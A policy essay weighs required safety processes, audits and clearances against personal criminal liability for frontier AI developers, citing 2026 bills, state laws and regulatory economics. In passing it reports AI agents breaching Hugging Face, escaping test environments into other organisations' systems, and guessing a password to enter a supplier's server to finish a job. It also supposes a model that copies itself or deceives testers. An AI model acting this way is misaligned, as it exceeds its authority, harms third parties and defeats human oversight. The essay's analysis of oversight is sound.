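# Holding AI Developers to Account: Required Safety Processes or Personal Criminal Liability

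## The two tools and how to judge them

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. Policy writers call them frontier developers, though each law or bill defines the group differently. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). Congress has yet to pass this or any similar bill. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and they want to legislate. It is still unclear which ideas could survive into a final law, according to AP's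 *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Most proposals for making AI developers careful use one of two tools. Some require the company to plan for dangers, check itself and let outsiders inspect it. Others expose the people who run the company or work in it to prosecution. Food plants, mines and banks have been subject to both for decades, which is why they come up in debates about AI.

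### Duties that fall on the company

A process mandate legally requires a firm to plan, document, carry out and check its own safety measures, but leaves most of the details to the firm. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. A rule can apply while the work is being done, such as by specifying which oven a meat plant must use, or to the result, such as by limiting the bacteria in the meat. A process mandate applies earlier, at the planning stage.

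The US Department of Agriculture issued rules of this type for meat and poultry plants in 1996. A plant that makes cooked sausage, for example, draws a flow chart of its production and lists what could go wrong at each step. It then marks its critical control points, the steps at which it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. For the oven, the plant sets a minimum temperature, decides how often someone will check it, and writes down how staff will respond if a batch falls short. They must find and fix the cause, prevent it from happening again, and keep the batch off the market. Government inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples, but the plant does not need their approval to start. The plant breaks the law if its plan proves inadequate or it ships contaminated meat.

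The closest equivalent in AI is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing the safety of their models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). One of its sponsors was revising the text in November.

Controls are the checks inside a company, such as monitoring, sign-offs and audits, that make sure people follow its rules. In the sausage plant they are the temperature log, the supervisor's signature under it and the auditor who compares the log with the oven. A mandate requires a firm to have controls, but a firm can also adopt them without one, as AI chief executives promised in the voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September 2026.

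Release clearance goes further, because a company must get approval before it releases a product. A drug company, for example, may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the evidence and approved it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would extend this requirement to AI by having a new federal department approve qualifying advanced models before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

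A power to stop a release is weaker than a requirement for clearance before release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October that would let the government block a model only with a judge's approval, and only if there were an imminent risk of it killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Under both bills, a release would go ahead unless the government made the case against the model, whereas a drug maker has to make the case for its product before selling it.

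Staff clearance determines which employees can be trusted with sensitive access. Before a US nuclear power plant lets a worker into its protected areas without an escort, federal rules require checks on the person's identity, work history, criminal record and psychological fitness. The plant operator decides under these rules, but for secret weapons work the government itself decides. At an AI developer, clearance would determine who may copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or switch off its safeguards.

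### Liability that falls on a person

Personal criminal liability means that an individual faces prosecution, a criminal record and possibly prison. For example, if a mine manager knows that a gas monitor has stopped working and orders the shift to carry on, prosecutors can charge him in his own name, whether or not they also charge the mining company.

The Sanders–Casar bill combines a clearance system with prison terms of up to 20 years for certain company decision-makers, and for outsiders, who recklessly violate it. Crowell & Moring note that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. That wording could apply to engineers as well as chief executives.

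How much a law of this kind threatens anyone depends on its fault standard, which is what a prosecutor must prove about the accused person's state of mind or care. The standards can be ranked by how much they require the prosecutor to prove. Suppose a manager approves the release of an AI agent, a program that carries out multistep tasks on its own, and the agent breaks into a hospital's network.

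| Fault standard | What the prosecutor must prove about the manager |
|---|---|
| Intent | She wanted the agent to break in |
| Knowledge | She knew that it was practically certain to break in |
| Recklessness | She knew of a serious risk that it would, and went ahead without good reason |
| Negligence | She did not see the risk, but a careful manager in her post would have |
| Nothing (strict liability) | Only that she approved the release and the break-in followed |

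A law that requires proof of intent would catch almost nobody in a case like this, because the break-in can happen without anyone at the developer wanting it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made a similar point at a Senate hearing covered in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He said the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. In a civil lawsuit, strict liability means paying for harm without proof of fault, a familiar rule for defective products. Sending someone to prison without proof of fault is much harder to defend.

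Real bills combine different levels of fault. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would face civil and criminal liability for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. "Had reason to know" is close to negligence, so prosecutors would have to prove less against a developer than against an operator. Murphy said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". But most developers are companies, which cannot be imprisoned, so his claim holds only if prosecutors can also prove the offence against the head of the company.

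A state can also punish a person or a firm without a criminal conviction. To convict, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A civil penalty requires less proof, and it is a sum of money that an employer may be able to pay on an employee's behalf. The Kill Switch Act uses civil penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that broke the ordinary rules every day for a year could owe $730 million, which is more than the $500 million in yearly revenue at which the bill starts to apply. That would badly hurt a firm near the threshold, but for a firm many times larger it might be "just another line item", as Giorgos Tsetis (2026) describes corporate fines in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*. Tsetis, who co-founded a supplements company and holds stakes in Anthropic and xAI, wants AI leaders to face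 personal consequences, but he doesn't specify whether these should be civil or criminal.

A ban takes away a person's right to hold certain jobs without necessarily making them a criminal. For example, in a civil case brought by securities regulators, a US court can bar someone from serving as a director or officer of a public company. How much a ban hurts depends on the person's career. A thirty-year-old engineer probably loses more than a founder who has already made a fortune.

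### How penalties deter

Economists start from a simple multiplication:

expected penalty = chance of being punished × size of the penalty

George Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), which builds on Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one in ten chance of conviction. As a first approximation, this deters as much as a $100 fine that every offender pays. If lawmakers raised the fine to $100,000, but the new offence was so hard to prove that only one offender in 10,000 paid, the expected penalty would fall to $10 and the law would deter about a tenth as much.

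Catching very few offenders and punishing them severely has drawbacks, though the formula seems to favor it because inspectors and trials cost money while a bigger fine costs almost nothing. Stigler argued that penalties must leave people something to lose. A thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. An AI law that set the same prison term for filing an incident report late as for releasing a model without permission would have this problem. Courts also convict some innocent people, and longer sentences make those mistakes more harmful.

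In the formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its size, but research on ordinary crime suggests otherwise. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes from recent reviews that the certainty of being caught deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence*, a bulletin for policymakers, calls even draconian punishment ineffective when offenders see only a slim chance of being caught. The bulletin draws on an essay by Nagin, so the two findings are not independent, and its advice is about police and prisons, not company executives. A chief executive plans further ahead than most burglars, has more to lose from an arrest, and employs lawyers who can estimate the odds. Severity may count for more with such people, but the general research on crime cannot settle that.

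The formula also applies to company duties. An inspector can discover a missing hazard plan before anyone falls ill. Unless the law punishes the dangerous decision itself, a prosecutor must prove that a manager's decision caused a disaster, and so can act only after one happens. Process mandates therefore tend to make punishment more likely, while personal criminal liability tends to make it more severe.

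### Following the rules and preventing harm

Coglianese and Lazer define a regulation's effectiveness by its effect on the social goal it serves, which is the right test for both tools. A firm can follow the rules without reducing harm, and the breaches that inspectors can easily find may not be the ones that matter. A sausage plant with complete temperature logs has complied, but the logs don't show whether fewer of its customers get sick. Some firms produce the paperwork and structures that satisfy a rule without changing what they do, a practice called cosmetic compliance. A study that counts plans, audits or signatures will record all of these firms as successes.

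Enforcement agencies can fool themselves in the same way. Stigler's example was the Federal Trade Commission, which policed the labelling of furs and textiles. For fiscal 1966, it reported inspecting 12,625 plants and settling 213 cases at a cost of $1,272,000 plus overhead. Those figures measured the agency's activity but gave nobody a way to judge whether it was doing too much or too little. Counts of prosecuted managers have the same weakness, since a year without prosecutions may mean that managers obeyed the law or that nobody investigated them.

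In some industries, researchers can count the harm. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, official US estimates linked unsafe food to 76 million illnesses and about 5,000 deaths a year. The AI harms that most worry lawmakers are very large and very rare, and only a few companies could cause them. Ten years without such a harm after a new AI law would be weak evidence that the law worked, because there might have been none without it. Much of the evidence on the two tools therefore has to come from elsewhere, and people commonly misread it in three ways.

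The timing of safety laws can make them look more effective than they are. Legislatures tend to act just after disasters. The 1984 chemical accident at Bhopal, in India, killed more than 2,000 people and set US regulators on the way to a process mandate for chemical plants, which they adopted in 1992. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an industry loses ten workers in an ordinary year and forty in the year of an explosion, the next year's toll will probably be near ten again whatever the legislature does, because the explosion year was exceptional. (Statisticians call this regression to the mean.) Comparing only those two years would make a new law appear to have saved thirty lives. Managers and insurers may also improve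 safety on their own after a disaster. Better studies use data from many years before the law, or compare the industry with a similar one that the law didn't cover.

New laws also change what people report. If a trade has 100 accidents a year and firms report half of them, the official count is 50. If a process mandate then cuts accidents to 80 and its record-keeping rules raise the share reported to 80 percent, the official count rises to 64. The law appears to have failed, although it prevented a fifth of the accidents. Criminal liability could instead appear more effective than it is, if staff who feared prosecution stopped writing things down. Deaths are harder to hide than injuries or near misses, so studies that count deaths are more trustworthy on this point, though deaths are also rarer and their numbers vary more from year to year.

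Legislators also tend to change several things at once. The Sanders–Casar bill would create a federal department, require authorisation to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them, threaten decision-makers with prison, and let the government seize assets. If dangerous releases became rarer afterwards, nobody could tell which part was responsible, or whether the prison terms had added anything to the approvals. The most useful evidence on either tool comes from the less common cases where only one part of the law changed, or where the same change took effect in different places at different times.

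### The dispute

Both sides want AI developers to take more care, but they disagree about what makes a large organisation careful. The process position is that care comes from routines such as plans, tests, audits and, for the riskiest models, official permission, all of which work before anyone gets hurt. Anthropic's draft bill is a mild version of this position. Supporters of the personal position reply that companies can satisfy a checklist without becoming safer and can pay fines too small to matter to them, but an executive can't pass a prison sentence on to someone else. In Tsetis's words, "personal exposure makes you worry about what isn't on the list". Murphy's account of his bill also supports the personal position, as does Hawley's hostility to letting AI companies help write their own rules. The combined position, which the Sanders–Casar bill represents in a drastic form, is that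 required records would show who knew what, and the threat of prosecution would give those people a reason to keep the records honest. However, that threat could also give them a reason to keep no records.

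## The case for required processes, controls and clearances

Supporters of process mandates argue that a legislature needs something more specific to enforce than an order to be safe, but that AI developers know far more about their models than any official does. A process mandate makes developers use that knowledge, write down their conclusions and let others check them. Legal scholars developed this argument for older industries before anyone applied it to AI.

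### When a plan is better than a rule

Coglianese and Lazer judge an industry by how easily the government can measure the harm each firm does, and by how alike the firms are, both at any one time and from year to year. If inspectors can measure what comes out of a chimney, they can set a limit and let the factory decide how to meet it. If most factories use the same furnace and will still use it in ten years, officials can study one and order the rest to fit the same filter. When officials can't measure the harm and the firms differ or keep changing, both approaches work badly, and a duty to plan becomes the most promising option. It leaves decisions to the people who know most about the hazards, and managers may follow rules they wrote themselves more willingly than rules from a government.

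Frontier AI meets the condition about measurement, because nobody can use counts of past victims to work out the chance that a model will help someone build a biological weapon. It meets the condition about variety less well. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they use similar methods, so they are probably more alike than the country's meat plants. The case for flexibility therefore rests mostly on the speed of change. A rule that named the right tests for one year's models could be out of date before an agency finished revising it.

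Variety matters more once developers sell their models for thousands of uses. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) doubt that officials could write one set of fixed rules for software that recommends films, screens X-rays and steers cars. They also warn that fixed rules can backfire. If a law forbade developers to use any data about race, a hiring model might still learn to discriminate by using postcodes, and the developer, unable to look at race, might find this harder to notice. They would rather make firms keep their systems on a "leash", which gives the system room to move but requires human oversight. They still accept fixed rules for narrow dangers. A car's AI braking system can take the same test as any other brakes, and a law could make chatbots offer a crisis line to users who ask how to harm themselves.

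A rule that requires a firm to plan also needs to require it to carry out the plan. Coglianese and Lazer show why with a model of a firm that decides first whether to investigate a risk and then whether to act on what it finds. For example, a hypothetical developer could spend $5 million testing whether its new model can break into computer networks. The tests have a one in four chance of revealing a weakness that would cost the developer $40 million to fix, after allowing for any benefit to its business.

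Without a law, the developer saves money by not testing. If the law requires only testing, the developer may leave any weakness it finds unfixed. If the law requires only that firms fix what they find, the developer has another reason not to test. Under both duties, testing costs $5 million plus a one in four chance of a $40 million fix, or $15 million on average. The expected penalty therefore has to exceed $15 million for skipping the tests and $40 million for ignoring a known weakness.

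Coglianese and Lazer think that this situation, in which a firm has too little reason either to plan or to act, is probably the most common. Massachusetts treats toxic chemicals as an exception. It makes heavy users plan to use less but doesn't make them follow the plans, on the theory that many will discover savings and act on them. Some AI safety work may also pay for itself, since a developer whose model leaks customers' files will lose customers. Making a model refuse dangerous biology questions is less likely to pay for itself, because it also frustrates scientists who pay to use the model.

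### Why paying afterwards is not enough

Instead of requiring safety processes, lawmakers could make developers pay for the harm they cause. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He favoured liability on two grounds: firms usually know more than regulators about their own risks, and a liability system costs money mainly when someone gets hurt, whereas inspection costs money every year. He favoured safety rules because a firm may be unable to pay for the harm it does, or may never face a successful lawsuit. Shavell concluded that the best policy would often use both. A process mandate weakens the argument about firms' knowledge, since it leaves most safety decisions to the firm.

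Another invented example shows the problem with a firm that can't pay for the damage it causes. A developer with $50 billion in assets is about to release a model that has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $500 billion in damage. For $1 billion, it could cut that chance to 1 in 1,000. That would reduce the expected damage from $5 billion to $0.5 billion, saving society $4.5 billion, far more than the precaution costs. But the developer can lose only the $50 billion it has, so the precaution cuts its own expected loss by only $450 million, from $500 million to $50 million, and it has no financial reason to spend $1 billion. Raising the damages to $5 trillion wouldn't change its incentive, because it still couldn't pay more than $50 billion.

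Nuclear power raises the same problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the industry's liability for a US radiological accident at the most insurance it can get. The cap helps victims receive money quickly, but a meltdown could do far more damage than the capped amount could cover.

A rich developer may also escape paying damages if its victims are unlikely to win in court. Suppose that the developer in the example could pay the whole $500 billion, but victims had only a one in five chance of winning. The $1 billion precaution would then save it only $900 million in expected damages. A chance that low is plausible for some AI harms. If terrorists released a virus after getting help from two companies' chatbots and a textbook, victims might spend years trying to prove which of the three had mattered. In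 the worst disasters, the company might no longer exist, or the people with a right to sue might be dead. The expected payment would then be close to zero, even if the law made the company liable.

Criminal law avoids part of this problem, since a person with no money can still go to prison. But prosecutors must trace the harm to its cause, and they need surviving defendants and working courts.

Shavell's argument is weaker for smaller disasters. The American laws and bills described below define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Several frontier developers could pay $1 billion, so at that level the case for safety rules depends on their being hard to sue. Their inability to pay becomes decisive only for much larger harms.

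### One model from start to finish

A process mandate usually follows a cycle that engineers call plan, do, check, act. The following example involves a developer preparing a model that can work as an agent on customers' computers. The figures are invented, but the steps match those in current laws and bills.

Staff start with a risk assessment, which lists ways the model could contribute to a disaster. For example, a criminal might ask it to attack a hospital, it might break into a computer that nobody told it to touch, or a spy might steal its weights. For each risk, staff estimate how likely it is and how bad it would be, and work out how they would detect it.

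The staff then set thresholds, results that will require them to add safeguards or stop. Under one threshold, the company will treat the model as a serious hacking risk if it takes over a simulated company network in more than 10 percent of attempts. The staff write this down before they see any results, because if they waited until the week of the launch, they would have a strong reason to choose a threshold that the model passed.

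The testers switch off the model's safeguards to find out what it can do, then run 200 attempts. The model succeeds in 31 (15.5 percent), so it crosses the threshold. Engineers add a filter that blocks hacking requests, and outside specialists try to get around it, an exercise known as red-teaming. They succeed in 6 of 300 attempts.

A release committee reads the results, including the objections of a tester who thinks six failures are too many. The committee could release the model to everyone, delay it or restrict it. It decides to give the public a version without the hacking abilities and a few security firms the full version. The members sign a page explaining the decision.

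An outside audit can show whether a company follows its own safety rules. Suppose a company requires staff to review, within a day, every session its software flags as suspicious. Six months after release, an auditor picks 100 flags at random and finds that staff reviewed only 71 in time because the company had too few reviewers. Nobody could have learned this by reading the rule. An auditor can also find gaps in the original plan. Coglianese and Crum suggest that this might have helped in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road at night. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but its software couldn't classify her. An outside reviewer might have asked for more testing at night.

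Then an agent working for a customer guesses a password and enters a supplier's server to get a file it needs. The developer stops the agent, saves its logs and reports the incident to the authorities. The investigation shows that the testers had measured whether the model could hack when asked, but had never checked whether it would hack to finish an ordinary job. The developer adds that test, publishes the change with its reasons and uses the updated list of tests for its next model. Nobody knew the test was needed when the cycle began, so a legislature couldn't have put it in a statute.

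### What the law requires now

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for frontier AI developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report their findings on catastrophic risk when they release a new model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

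New York used much of the same wording when it amended its law. The bill amending the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the steps that a framework must cover, including thresholds, outside assessments, and the protection of unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

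The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out these duties in more detail. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to decide in advance which risks they will accept and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

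| Law | Main duty | Outside auditor | Who pays | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days | None | Developers pay for their own compliance, the state for enforcement | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | None | Developers share the cost of the state office | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
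| EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions | Developers pay their evaluators, the EU its own officials | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties look small beside the earlier example, in which a developer would run an honest test only if it faced an expected penalty of more than $15 million. A single New York fine of $1 million falls far short of that, even if the state catches every offender. In the EU, a developer with $40 billion in yearly turnover could owe $1.2 billion. State laws may still have some effect because customers, journalists and employees can compare a company's conduct with its published framework, but the fines alone give a large developer little reason to look for expensive problems.

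The definitions also leave gaps. In New York, theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If an agent escaped its developer's control and broke into another company, as happened at Hugging Face, the developer wouldn't have to report it under the loss-of-control heading unless someone got hurt. Regulators would hear least about near misses, which could teach them the most before a disaster.

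### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The two-page White House accord of September 2026, signed by leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, sets out four layers of checks. As Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. A separate internal team should check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor should then assess the controls again. A committee of independent board members should receive reports from all of these groups and make sure the company acts on them.

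This is a sensible design, with more outside checking than California or New York requires. A team that judges its own monitoring might not report that 29 of every 100 flags go unread. The auditor can also report to a board committee, which outranks the managers responsible. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company can drop a layer without breaking any new rule.

The promise may have some legal weight anyway. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards can already affect negligence cases, because American courts ask what a reasonable firm would have done. They cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat owner for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A victim's lawyer could argue that a company that signed the accord knew what reasonable care meant.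 However, this argument would help only after an accident, when Shavell's problems apply.

The July 2026 text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would turn most of these layers into law. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and add duties as the developer grows. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework and whether its internal controls worked. The developer would pay the auditor, but the fee couldn't depend on the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other.

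A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would judge whether the framework was good enough, since a company could follow a framework that tested for the wrong things. At least every six months, the verifier would have to report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its response. The bill doesn't require the developer to carry out every recommendation, but it leaves the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory.

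Fines could reach $1 million for each violation, and each further day would count as a new violation. If a developer in the earlier example skipped its $5 million tests, its fines would pass $15 million on the sixteenth day, provided that somebody caught it and a court imposed the full amount.

Anthropic's draft bill has many of the same parts. Law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), lists required tests, published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protections and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind the bill names would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

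The bills differ most on how the government could stop a dangerous model, since Anthropic's draft requires a judge's approval first and the FRONTIER Act doesn't. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order from the Secretary of Commerce would take effect as soon as the developer received it, and the Secretary could skip the usual warning if the danger were urgent enough. The developer could demand a hearing, and the department would have to hold it and issue a decision within 30 days. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaced it with a renewable final order lasting 90 days. Courts couldn't review the matter until there was a final order, except to hear constitutional claims.

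The choice between the judge and the Secretary depends on which mistake seems worse. If a model is copying itself onto other companies' servers, a day spent preparing for court could be too long. But 45 days without its main product would cost a developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue nearly $5 billion, and a Secretary serves a president who may have friends and enemies among AI companies. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by making its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would similarly bar other agencies from suspending models.

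Both bills would also override some state law. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers about risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, though states could still protect children and enforce general consumer law. Developers would have a single set of rules to follow, but states could no longer make up for a weak federal office in those areas if it turned out to be one.

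### Permission to release and permission to touch the weights

New York requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it operates a frontier model in the state. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners and contact details. Unlike a licensing body, the state office does not have to judge whether the model is safe. The FRONTIER Act has a similar filing and no approval stage. Under both, the developer's own committee decides whether to release the model.

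The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would instead give that decision to officials through a federal permit system. In a milder version, which Coglianese and Crum suggest for systems with a bad record, officials would approve the developer's safety plan rather than each model. Approval would be most useful when a company is under pressure to launch. If a competitor is about to release a model, the company's release committee may accept a weak test result that an official with nothing to gain from the launch would reject. An official would also see any missing tests before the public used the model, while an auditor might find them months later.

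Approval at release would come too late for other dangers. Mascellino lists four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems, as well as testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI. Requiring a permit to sell those models wouldn't have prevented these incidents, because they happened during the companies' own testing. Thieves can also steal a model's weights before release. This is why the New York reports on internal use matter, and why the FRONTIER Act would make verifiers assess internal use and let the Secretary suspend development as well as sales.

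Staff clearance is meant to stop insiders from stealing or altering a model before anyone outside the company sees it. Current frameworks must describe how the company protects its model weights, but neither New York's law nor the FRONTIER Act requires background checks. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, recommended that developers limit the number of people with access and run programmes to detect insider threats. A stricter proposal would follow the nuclear industry in checking each person's identity, work history, finances and criminal record before allowing access to the weights.

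The number of people with access may matter more than the quality of the vetting. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the model weights in a given year. If 2,000 people have access, the chance that at least one of them steals the weights is about 18 percent. Vetting that halved each person's chance of stealing them would cut this to about 10 percent. Limiting access to 50 people, with no vetting, would cut it to 0.5 percent.

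Vetting would catch an applicant with a false identity or a history of selling secrets. Unless the checks continued after hiring, it wouldn't catch an engineer who passes in January and runs into debt in June. It also wouldn't stop an honest employee from switching off a safeguard by mistake, or an AI agent from using an employee's password. Developers recruit from all over the world, and they would lose researchers who failed a government's test for reasons unrelated to trustworthiness.

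### What nobody knows, and who knows it first

The most serious objection to process mandates is that nobody can yet say which controls are enough. A sausage maker can look up the temperature that kills bacteria, but there is no comparable number for a model that may be able to deceive its testers. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised, but not that a model that passes them is safe. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which requires probabilities that experts can't estimate with any confidence.

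As a partial answer, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues propose in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) to begin with broad principles, such as a duty to keep frontier systems safe and secure, supervise closely how developers apply them, and turn them into specific rules as evidence builds up. Ignorance is an even bigger problem for detailed rules than for planning duties, since a lawmaker who writes detailed rules now would have to guess. A process mandate at least makes companies record their guesses and find out which were wrong. This favors planning duties over detailed rules, but it doesn't prove that planning duties are enough. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash doubted that such methods were reliable enough to be the main means of environmental protection. Evidence from older industries is needed to judge whether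 they reduce harm in practice.

Another objection is that the regulator gets most of its information from the company it regulates. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a firm has a reason to hide any fix it discovers that would help the public but cost the firm money. Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing supervision, companies may just "go through the motions", and they conclude that officials or other outsiders need to audit firms.

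The FRONTIER Act would only partly reduce this dependence. Verifiers would have a right to see unredacted records and interview staff. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This would give it a strong reason to record its doubts. But the bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, and developers would still choose their own verifiers from those with a licence. Since few companies would be large enough to need a verifier, one might get most of its income from a single client and be reluctant to lose it.

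Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues therefore want governments to urgently build their own expertise. An official who could rerun the 200 hacking attempts wouldn't have to take the company's word that only 31 succeeded.

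## The case for making named individuals criminally responsible

Even if an official reruns a developer's tests, the developer's managers will decide without the official present whether a bad result should delay a launch. Supporters of personal criminal liability want the people who make that decision to face greater personal risk. They complain that shareholders pay a company's fine, although most had no say, while the executives who took the risk keep their pay and the gains on their own shares.

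### Why punish people as well as companies

Tsetis argues from his own career selling hair-growth supplements. He says that knowing he would be legally accountable for any harm kept him awake at night. It made him look for risks early, insist on hearing bad news and accept delays that cost money. He points out that AI executives can already face personal penalties for misstating revenue to investors, but not for decisions that could contribute to a large cyberattack. He wouldn't punish every failure. He has in mind leaders who release a system they know poses serious risks, underfund their safety teams or ignore those teams' warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public.

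This is one founder's view of his own diligence, and it can't show how he would have behaved without the threat. As an investor in Anthropic and xAI, he would bear some of the cost of such a law, but he also expects the law to win customers' trust, which would make his shares more valuable.

In an op-ed for Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the economist Dean Baker says he thinks criminal liability is simpler than regulation because state prosecutors can use existing law without waiting for the federal government. He would welcome sensible regulation, but he doubts that an AI regulator would be an improvement if its head were like those now running major federal departments. He sets aside human extinction and concentrates on smaller disasters that he considers far more likely. An AI system might break into a city's traffic controls and cause crashes, falsify the data from a drug trial,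 or wreck a bank's records. Courts and defendants would survive all of these, so prosecutors could still bring charges.

Baker compares testing AI without proper safeguards to drunk driving, which the law punishes even when the driver gets home safely. The comparison is a good reply to the complaint that criminal law applies only after a disaster. But American drivers know the legal limit, which is a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent in almost every state, and AI has no such number. A legislature that wanted to punish the risk itself would have to define the offense some other way, perhaps as releasing a model without a required approval.

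*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2025) proposes strict liability for harm caused by AI systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. Makers of more limited and controllable systems would get safe harbours that protect them from that liability. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks nobody can reliably predict what the most capable systems will do. He therefore sees building one at all as the mistake, whether or not the builder foresaw the particular accident. His proposal gives companies a reason to choose safer designs, but it would be hard to extend to prison terms.

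The senators behind the current bills argue mainly that companies' promises are weak. At a September hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said companies could simply stop being "morally bound" by the White House accord (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Hawley predicted at the same hearing that developers who expected to be liable would pay "a little bit more attention" to how they trained their agents (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). His claim is modest and concerns companies, but Murphy also wants to hold the responsible executives to account.

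### What the theory adds

In a 1981 article on corporate punishment, the law professor John Coffee took his title from an old complaint that a company has "no soul to damn" and "no body to kick". He described a "deterrence trap", in which the fine needed to deter a crime is more than the company can pay. If investigators detect a crime one time in twenty, for example, deterring a $1 billion gain requires a fine of more than $20 billion. As fines approach the limit of what a company can pay, they also hurt workers, lenders and customers who did nothing wrong, which makes courts reluctant to impose them.

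Coffee also doubted that threatening a company with punishment deters the people inside it whose decisions matter. A middle manager who will lose her job this year if she misses a target may take a risk that could cost the company heavily years later, when she has moved on. He suggested that a convicted company should issue new shares to a fund for victims instead of paying cash. This would reduce the value of every existing share, including those held by managers, without using money needed for wages. The loss would matter to a founder with a large holding but hardly at all to a manager with few shares.

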